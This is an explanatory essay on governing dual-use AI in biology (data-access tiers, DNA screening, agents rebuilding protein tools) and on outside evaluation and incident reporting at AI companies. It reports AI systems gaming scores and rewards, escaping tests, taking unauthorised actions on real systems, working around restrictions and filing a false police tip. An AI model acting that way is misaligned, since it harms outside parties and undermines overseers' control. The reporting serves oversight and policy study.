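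Requiring developers to offer a model online for a set period before releasing its weights would give them time to act on the results of such tests. If testers found a serious danger, the developer could still correct or withdraw the model, and software makers could use it to repair their products before the weights were released. The wait would need to last at least as long as an urgent patch takes, perhaps 30 to 60 days, and longer for models that help with harms no patch can fix. It would burden researchers and small firms that need their own copy, but they could use the online version in the meantime.

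American law could require Amazon to wait before publishing a model's weights, but it could not require this of Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai. Chinese officials may have their own reasons to act. In October they proposed banning exports of AI technology for creating malicious software and restricting exports of tools that find flaws automatically, according to Internetua's summary of a Reuters report. If those rules covered downloadable models, the Chinese government could require its developers to wait before publishing such models.

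## Limiting access to biological AI tools and their training data

Developers of biological AI tools, like Moonshot and Z.ai, must decide whether to release their models' weights, but some of their models are far cheaper to copy. In October 2026 researchers reported that AI agents had trained working substitutes for part of a well-known tool within half a day, for about $20 an attempt. Withholding code or weights may therefore delay copying less in biology than it does with large language models. Some scientists instead want to restrict the data used to train the tools.

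### What the tools do and what developers release

AlphaFold, a biological AI tool, predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of amino acids that make it up. ProteinMPNN does the reverse, proposing a sequence that should fold into a shape the user has chosen. Evo 2, trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, can write long stretches of new genome. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Nobody has published a comparable result for a new virus that infects people.

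During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists used biological AI models to predict which variants would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines. Someone trying to cause harm could want the same predictions.

Biosecurity specialists at first thought of chatbots and biological tools as separate risks. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, says that chatbots "raise the floor" by helping novices, while biological tools "raise the ceiling" for experts. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, blur that distinction because they could help people modify a biological tool or build their own.

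Developers can publish a tool's paper, code, training data and weights separately. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) notes that some developers release only part of a tool, either to protect its commercial value or to limit misuse.

Most developers of biological AI tools do little to limit access to them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a survey that found 1,107 tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. More than four-fifths of the 57 had at least one open-source component. Among the tools that the researchers considered potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open. They found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to obtain, so developers do not seem to have restricted the riskier tools more. The American pathogen policy of July 2026 does little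 to change this, because it exempts most purely computational work.

Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose that developers set access conditions according to each tool's risk. The proposal comes from NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) treats managed access to finished tools as a companion to proposals for restricting the data that goes into them.

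Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did with material on hacking. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, and the model performed poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Other researchers then retrained it on 110 human viruses and restored some of what was missing, including a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. Anyone with the weights and the missing data could do the same, so excluding data from one model protects little if the data is freely available elsewhere.

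### Biosecurity Data Levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling some data before any AI developer gets it. They argue that computing power and programming help are now easy to find, while producing good laboratory data on viruses still takes money and expertise. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for early genetic engineering.

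The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what an AI model could learn from it. These levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

| Level | Kind of data | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All other biological data, which is the vast majority | Anyone |
| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users with managed access, whose activity the provider logs |
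| 2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread to new species, survive or escape detection | Users who have proved their identity |
| 3 | Data on what makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease or resist immunity and treatment | Users with approval for a particular purpose |
| 4 | Data on altered viruses that are more dangerous than natural ones and could cause a human pandemic | Users who pass additional screening |

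All the data scientists have already published would stay open, and so would most new data. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because doctors and vaccine developers then need results immediately.

One proposal would have Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write rules for pathogen data. Before collecting any data, a project's lead scientist would classify it, ideally with a simple tool from the board. A local or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline, and the board would review the most worrying projects. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would bind companies as well as universities, unlike most American research rules.

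The scheme assumes that models need laboratory measurements of what a virus does, because its genetic sequence alone reveals too little. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict how well a virus will fare from its sequence alone. If that approach keeps improving, protecting the measurements at levels 3 and 4 will achieve less, and the scheme would need revising. Level 1 looks like the weakest part, because scientists have already published so many viral sequences that restricting new ones would inconvenience many researchers while depriving an attacker of little.

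Data controls could also make it less risky for developers to publish model weights, if the controls kept attackers from getting the data needed to retrain a model for harm.

### Working in a trusted research environment

At the two highest levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send their code there and take away only results that someone has checked. Health researchers already study patient records in such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States.

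Suppose a university team wants to use level 3 data to predict which changes would help a human virus evade antibodies, so that vaccine makers can prepare for them. The team members would prove who they are, describe the project and perhaps take a biosecurity course. Their university would sign an agreement limiting how they could use the data. The team would then log in with a physical security key and train its model on an isolated machine, using only approved software. The system would record what they did and look for unusual behaviour, such as a sudden attempt to copy much of the dataset.

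When the team finished, a reviewer would check whatever it wanted to take out of the system. The reviewer could normally approve summary statistics, but would have to hold back dangerous sequences and detailed laboratory instructions. If the team's model had been trained on especially hazardous data, the model's weights might have to stay in the system too.

Another approved team could rerun the work on the same data, so some independent checking would still be possible, but a scientist without approval could read the paper and not test its main claim.

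### Cost, delay and unequal access

These systems are expensive, and training large AI models takes far more computing power than most studies of patient records. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that small laboratories could not afford to build their own. They want Congress to pay for a shared platform, with user fees covering some of the running costs. If Congress passed the restrictions without funding the platform, rich universities and companies could continue their research while smaller groups dropped out.

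Delay is also a serious risk. The National Institutes of Health already restricts access to individuals' genetic data, and its committees can take months to consider a request. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and appealing is difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues propose guaranteed response times, but meeting them would require enough reviewers. Restrictions that begin before the review system is ready can halt research, as happened with the suspended tuberculosis projects.

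The burden would also fall unevenly. Newcomers gained most from easier access to DuPont's mice, and they are the people an access committee knows least about. A scientist in a country with frequent outbreaks may work at an institution that American reviewers have never heard of. And if other countries kept publishing the same kind of data, American researchers would bear the burden while attackers downloaded the data from abroad.

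These objections are strongest against broad controls. At level 4 the data is rare, few people need it and the possible harm is very large, so it is reasonable to require an application and a secure computer. The case for level 3 controls depends on whether the board can define the level narrowly enough to exclude ordinary vaccine and drug research.

### Microsoft's study of DNA orders

A harmful design on a computer can't hurt anyone until someone makes it, and researchers usually buy the DNA they need from specialist companies. Those companies use software to screen for dangerous orders. In 2023, while preparing for a workshop on AI safety at the University of Washington, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft used AI to redesign harmful proteins on a computer, without making any of them. They found that screening software could miss many of the new versions.

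According to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised the researchers at the workshop not to distribute the first version of their paper. They instead followed coordinated disclosure, working confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and officials to improve the software. Microsoft says that DNA companies around the world received the resulting patch. *Science* published the study on 2 October 2025, about two years after the discovery. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, the study's web page, the main conclusion is that updated software can flag harmful proteins even after AI has altered their sequences.

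The published paper omits the most sensitive data and code. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains how other scientists can get them from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. Applicants state their identity, employer and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. IBBIS divides the material into tiers by hazard, so an applicant who needs only the less sensitive data can receive it without the software. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise to keep the material confidential.

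IBBIS can release material to everyone once the danger has passed. If it closes, another trusted organisation will take over. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently.

This arrangement is close to what the American biosecurity board wanted for the bird flu papers in 2012, when no agency was willing to run it. Microsoft believes *Science* is the first leading journal to formally endorse one like it. But Microsoft's problem was easier to solve, because the defenders were a fairly small group of companies that could install a patch before publication. Flu researchers had no equivalent of a patch and many more readers to vet.

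The study also does not show that AI can easily produce working toxins that pass screening. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) made redesigned versions of harmless proteins and tested them in a laboratory. They concluded that the design tools of the time could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it evaded screening and still worked. Testing the designs took a lot of time, skill and money.

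In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested four patched screening tools against a harder version of the problem. Two performed well without further changes and exceeded the standard in the US government's screening framework. The other two improved after upgrades. The team still called for new approaches to screening, because AI design tools will keep improving too. Its members included staff of DNA suppliers and of RTX BBN, which makes screening software. They know the tools well, but a test by people with no stake in the results would be more convincing.

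### Rebuilding a tool from its description

Managed access to a tool works only if the people it excludes cannot easily build their own. Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, tested whether AI agents could do it for them. The researchers came from the UK's AI Security Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and they chose three tools of increasing complexity:

- a closed-source tool for designing drug-like molecules, which they did not name for commercial reasons
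- ProteinMPNN, which dates from 2022
- RFdiffusion3, released in September 2025, which generates new protein structures

They gave the job to four coding agents, two using closed models (Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two using open-weight models (Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T). A fifth model, Claude Fable 5, refused. In each attempt, the agent received either only the abstract of the paper describing the tool or the full paper with its supplements. It had no internet access and had to train its version within 12 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). Each agent made three attempts under each condition, for a total of 72.

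The agents could design their versions however they liked, because the researchers scored only how well each one worked. They called the score reproduction fidelity:

fidelity = (score of the agent's version ÷ score of the released tool) × 100%

For ProteinMPNN, the underlying score was the share of a natural protein's amino acids that the tool could recover from the protein's shape. The released tool recovered 50.9%. Claude Opus 5's best attempt had a fidelity of 112.5%, which means it recovered about 57%.

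The table gives the average fidelity of each agent's three attempts, first with the abstract and then with the full paper.

| Agent | Molecule designer | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.6%, 100.7% | 101.0%, 109.5% | 19.6%, 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.8%, 99.5% | 82.1%, 90.5% | 101.1%, 99.6% (by copying known structures) |
| Kimi K3 | 100.7%, 99.2% | 87.1%, 92.0% | 0%, 0% |
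| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 100.5%, 99.9% | 67.9%, 76.7% | 2.1%, 18.2% |

All four agents matched the molecule designer, but the test was easy. It measured only whether the molecules were chemically valid, and 97.5% of the original tool's molecules already were, so a perfect version would have scored only 102.6% of the original's result. A valid molecule may also be useless as a drug. The agents reproduced only the tool's basic generator, and the full product does much more.

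The ProteinMPNN result is more impressive. When the researchers ran ProteinMPNN's own training code for 12 hours on the same hardware, it reached 89% of the published performance. Claude Opus 5 did better when given only the abstract. The agent was working towards one score, so a fidelity above 100% doesn't mean it built a better tool overall.

No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, even though the test covered only its simplest function, generating the backbone of a single protein. GPT-5.6 Sol got high scores by returning structures from a collection of known proteins instead of training a model to invent them. In the two best attempts by Claude Opus 5, which scored 57.9% and 60.0%, almost none of the proteins had a beta sheet, a common structural feature found in nearly all the proteins from the released tool. But even the tool's own training code scored zero after 12 hours, so the time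 limit may have been a bigger obstacle than the agents' ability.

The average attempt cost $12.73 for the molecule designer, $19.22 for ProteinMPNN and $31.24 for RFdiffusion3, including AI use and the agent's GPU. All 72 attempts cost about $1,500. In the past, rebuilding a closed tool could take a large team of specialists, as with OpenFold, a reconstruction of AlphaFold2 that dozens of academics worked on. AlphaFold2 is much bigger than the models the agents copied successfully, and copying it would still cost far more than $20.

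Receiving the full paper raised the average fidelity for ProteinMPNN from 84.5% to 92.2% but made almost no difference for the molecule designer. The RFdiffusion3 results varied too much between attempts to show an effect.

One possible reason is that the AI companies had already trained their models on the papers. ProteinMPNN's code may also have been in the training data, since both the paper and the code have been public for years. The researchers used another AI model to search the agents' working notes for details that the agents had not been given. It found clear signs of prior exposure in seven of the 72 attempts and possible signs in 17 more. Most of these were among the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts, 17 of which it flagged. The researchers also compared the agents' code with the original code. The largest average overlap was 6.3%, for Claude Opus 5 when it had only ProteinMPNN's abstract.

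An agent can remember an idea without copying the code, so a small overlap in code does not rule out memorisation. The ProteinMPNN result may therefore overstate how well an agent would do with an unfamiliar tool. The molecule designer avoids part of this problem because its code has never been public, but its test was the easiest of the three. None of the tests is a demanding check of whether an agent can rebuild a tool it has never seen.

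The experiment also leaves open whether withholding data works, because the researchers gave the agents suitable training data in every attempt. For RFdiffusion3, they added an existing model for predicting protein structures. Providing the data was realistic for ProteinMPNN, whose training data comes from a public archive of protein structures. An outsider rebuilding a tool that depends on restricted virus data would have to steal the data, produce it in a laboratory or find a substitute, and the researchers tested none of these. Muthupandiyan and colleagues concluded that withholding code does not by itself keep control of a tool, and that data controls deserve more study. A useful next experiment would give agents the full paper and withhold the data.

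### Whether laboratory skill is still a barrier

Some scientists worry less about published tools and papers because using them takes tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term covers very different skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

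As evidence, they cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine that American institutions awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter an annual genetic engineering competition. These figures show that laboratory skills are common, but they are weaker evidence about a novice working alone, because most of those students had teachers, equipment and classmates to help them.

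Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested novices directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The participants received training only in safety and how to use AI, and had to work out for themselves how to complete five tasks that together represented part of the work of making a virus.

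Access to AI did not help more people finish the laboratory work. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). By then, AI models did very well in written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, notes that OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based problems from about 5% to more than 17%.

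But the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but few did. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could change the result. Hong and colleagues calculated that they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing with AI.

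The intermediate results modestly favour AI. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. Across all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit, but it makes a very large benefit unlikely for those models and users. Participants in both groups said YouTube had helped them most, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading.

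*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) offered another explanation for the failures. The researchers studied the AI group's chat records and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks, in which people chose pieces of DNA on a computer and then joined them by hand. According to the original records, 56 people had asked for the right materials but only 12 finished the task, so the other 44 appeared to have failed at the manual work.

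The notebooks, however, showed that many people had asked for the right pieces along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 of the 56 people had both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 succeeded (41%), compared with 21% of the whole group. Choosing the pieces required no manual skill, and the AI models had often given bad advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions.

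The reanalysis weakens the trial as evidence for a lasting barrier, but some barrier remains, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. Those 29 may also have been more capable than the other participants, in which case better advice would help the others less than the 41% success rate suggests. The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because an attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials and carry out the whole project. It was harder in other ways, because participants had only four hours a day for eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help.

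Readers' lack of laboratory skill therefore makes publishing less dangerous, by an amount that depends on the reader and on the AI models available. It offers much less protection against a trained biologist, who already has the manual skills and may lack only a design or a dataset. The trial provides no evidence about such people, because its organisers excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

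## What outsiders may learn about unreleased AI models

The novices in that trial used AI models that were already on sale, so other researchers could argue about the results and repeat the work with newer models. Outsiders can't do this with a model its developer has not released. AI companies use their strongest models internally before selling them, and never release some of them.

Keeping a model private can stop criminals from misusing it, which is why Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. But a model can do damage before its release if employees misuse it, someone steals it, or it acts in ways nobody intended. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR therefore argued that companies should disclose how they decide to build more powerful models and how they limit the risks of using them internally. It did not ask them to disclose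 everything, because transparency sometimes conflicts with security.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes problems that only insiders could have seen. In February the company threw away three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks. In April it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of the environments. An outsider testing the finished model might notice bad behaviour but could not trace it to a faulty training environment.

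### METR's staff at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving METR this kind of access. It compared the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the six can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

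Anthropic said it did not publish the underlying information because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A reader who sees only a blacked-out passage cannot tell which reason applies.

The companies that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* approved which private information METR could disclose. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but evaluators who know that a company can block their work may soften it in advance.

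The companies gave up control over publication reluctantly. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication. People familiar with the talks said the companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Another person, who knew of past dealings with the companies, said that to judge a model's risk, an evaluator may need the information a company most wants to protect.

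AI developers' concern about leaks is reasonable, since METR works with several competing developers and is itself a target for attackers. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026 and probed its systems in May. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

### What METR could publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best available test of such access, although the work began two months before Anthropic announced the new arrangement. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that METR's staff saw internal training measurements and unreleased models' test scores, and interviewed researchers. They did not ask to use the models.

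Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. A year's improvement at the old pace would take six months at twice that pace, about nine months at 1.3 times and four months at three times. This uncertainty matters to anyone deciding how quickly to write new rules.

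The evidence METR could publish does little to narrow that range. Its main analysis of test scores gave a figure of 1.9, but other assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The team therefore relied on other evidence too, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what is missing but have to trust METR's assessment of it.

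METR's disagreements with Anthropic did become public. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The previous May, METR had publicly concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

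An unwelcome conclusion can therefore get out of Anthropic, but much of the evidence for it cannot. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is a serious loss because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. An accountant can certify a company's books against agreed standards, but an AI evaluator has to use judgment, and other scientists can't improve on a judgment without seeing its basis. *Total research transparency would be nice* adds the practical complaint that evaluators have to justify in advance each piece of information they want to share.

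One partial remedy is to have an outsider assess the redactions. In March 2026, Anthropic let METR read the complete version of a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR assessed the scope of the redactions and whether the company's stated reasons for them were sound. Such a review gives the public some protection against a company hiding an embarrassing fact by calling it a trade secret.

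### Parliament's request

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business and trade committee, asked Anthropic on 27 November for the unredacted version of METR's November assessment. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December. White (2026) wrote in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redacted information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify.

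Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case against publication but said the company could still show the material privately to a committee that had to judge the risks to the country.

White's reason is partly about safety, since techniques that speed up one company's research could speed up everyone's. But that is a reason to handle the material securely, and Anthropic has already shown it to an outside organisation. The company could let a few committee members or their technical advisers read the report under supervision, without giving them a copy. Refusing even that would suggest that competition matters more to the company than it has acknowledged.

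Parliament's interest also answers part of the criticism in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), which argues that METR is too small, has close social ties to AI companies, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot take away. METR acknowledges some of those ties, and wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had never meant to claim to provide "meaningful oversight". Its published criticisms of Anthropic show more independence than Gyges allows. The objection about authority is stronger. Bank examiners have legal authority, so a bank cannot ask them to leave, while METR can only publish its findings and hope that someone with power reads them.

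### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each with its own assignment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a plan to send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.

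| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What they may see | Internal tools and systems, almost as the company's risk team does | Whatever their agreed assignment covers |
| How long they stay | Anthropic has promised continuing access | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Who may redact | Anthropic, within narrow limits | OpenAI, to remove confidential information |
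| Who may delay publication | Anthropic has no veto, but agreeing on redactions can take time | OpenAI may request a delay |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September. AI safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new safety programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge, but praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them.

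Within three weeks, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reported that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. The limits could leave Apollo unable to say whether the models act against users or whether safeguards would catch them, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

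Limiting what an evaluator may examine can hide more than redacting its report. An evaluator whose report is redacted still knows what was removed and can warn readers that something important is missing, but one that was never allowed to look may have no finding to redact. Apollo Research had anticipated this and negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, which it called "meta-transparency". The public knows about the dispute partly because Apollo insisted on that right.

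None of the OpenAI assessors had published results by early December, so nobody yet knows how the company will use its power to redact or ask for delays. A delay can be justified if a report describes a weakness that attackers could exploit before OpenAI fixes it. A fixed time limit, like those used for disclosing software flaws, would stop the company from extending the delay just because the findings were embarrassing.

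### When a test harms someone outside

Evaluators can study only what they have time for, so the public also depends on companies to report their own accidents. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. The models included Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test system had left them connected.

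After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test, Anthropic searched for similar cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported in September that a wider search had raised the number of models involved to four. All had been taking tests built by the same partner. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected.

Anthropic also released the full record of one incident so that others could check its analysis. The company thought such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use and noted that Claude had never tried to hide its actions. But when its researchers altered the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked those systems. Publishing that result gave critics better evidence than a general assurance would have.

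Outside testers can cause such accidents too. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own security testing. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Government bodies rarely volunteer that their own safety tests have gone wrong, and the institute's report gave other evaluators a reason to check theirs.

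These incidents also show that outside testing carries risks. Evaluators often need a model without its usual safeguards to find out what it can do, and each organisation that receives such a model is another place where something can go wrong. Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models and resumed them after asking partners to improve isolation and monitoring. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. Stricter conditions for testers are sensible, but if a company stops sending its models out, the public loses an independent source of information about them.

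Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

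In one of these cases, in July, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted little police time. But Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

The police had good reason to object, because only Anthropic could have told them where the tip came from. Part of the delay probably came from how the company looked for problems, since it had acknowledged in August that it generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation records, and only after the tests were over. Telling a victim promptly carries little risk of misuse. Anthropic could have warned the police privately on the day it found the tip and published its analysis later, just as someone who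 finds a software flaw tells the maker first.

### What state laws require

Before the October disclosure, Chi Onwurah, the chair of a second Commons committee, asked the British government what companies must report, whether those requirements were adequate, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three US states have passed laws on the subject.

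California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model. They don't have to publish one for a model that stays inside the company, but must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

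Developers must tell the same office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The public cannot use California's records law to obtain these reports or the summaries on internal use. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary that does not identify companies. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to reveal that a company has not reported something.

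Under SB 53, developers may redact the documents they publish as needed to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. The requirement to describe redactions is similar to the right METR negotiated to tell readers about them, except that under SB 53 the company describes its own.

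SB 53 would probably not have required Anthropic to report the false police tip. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This narrow definition keeps officials from receiving too many trivial reports, but it also excludes near misses that could alert them to a danger before anyone is hurt.

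New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must then publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. New York also lets companies redact trade secrets. The shorter deadline will help officials respond, but the 72 hours start only once a company knows about an incident, so the deadline would not have made Anthropic find the police tip any sooner.

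An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time, SB 315, goes further. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The requirement gives outside scrutiny the legal backing that Gyges found missing from METR's arrangement, because a company will not be able to cancel an audit whose results it dislikes. How much the public learns will depend on what the auditors may publish.

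Lawsuits can also bring out information, because a judge can order a company to hand over documents that no reporting law covers, although companies often ask courts to seal them. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026) reports that the state sued the company in November over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

### The government's early look

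The federal government relies mainly on agreements with AI companies. In the White House Accord of September 2026, the companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House said that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, would hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

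The government also wants to examine new models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not get them back until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

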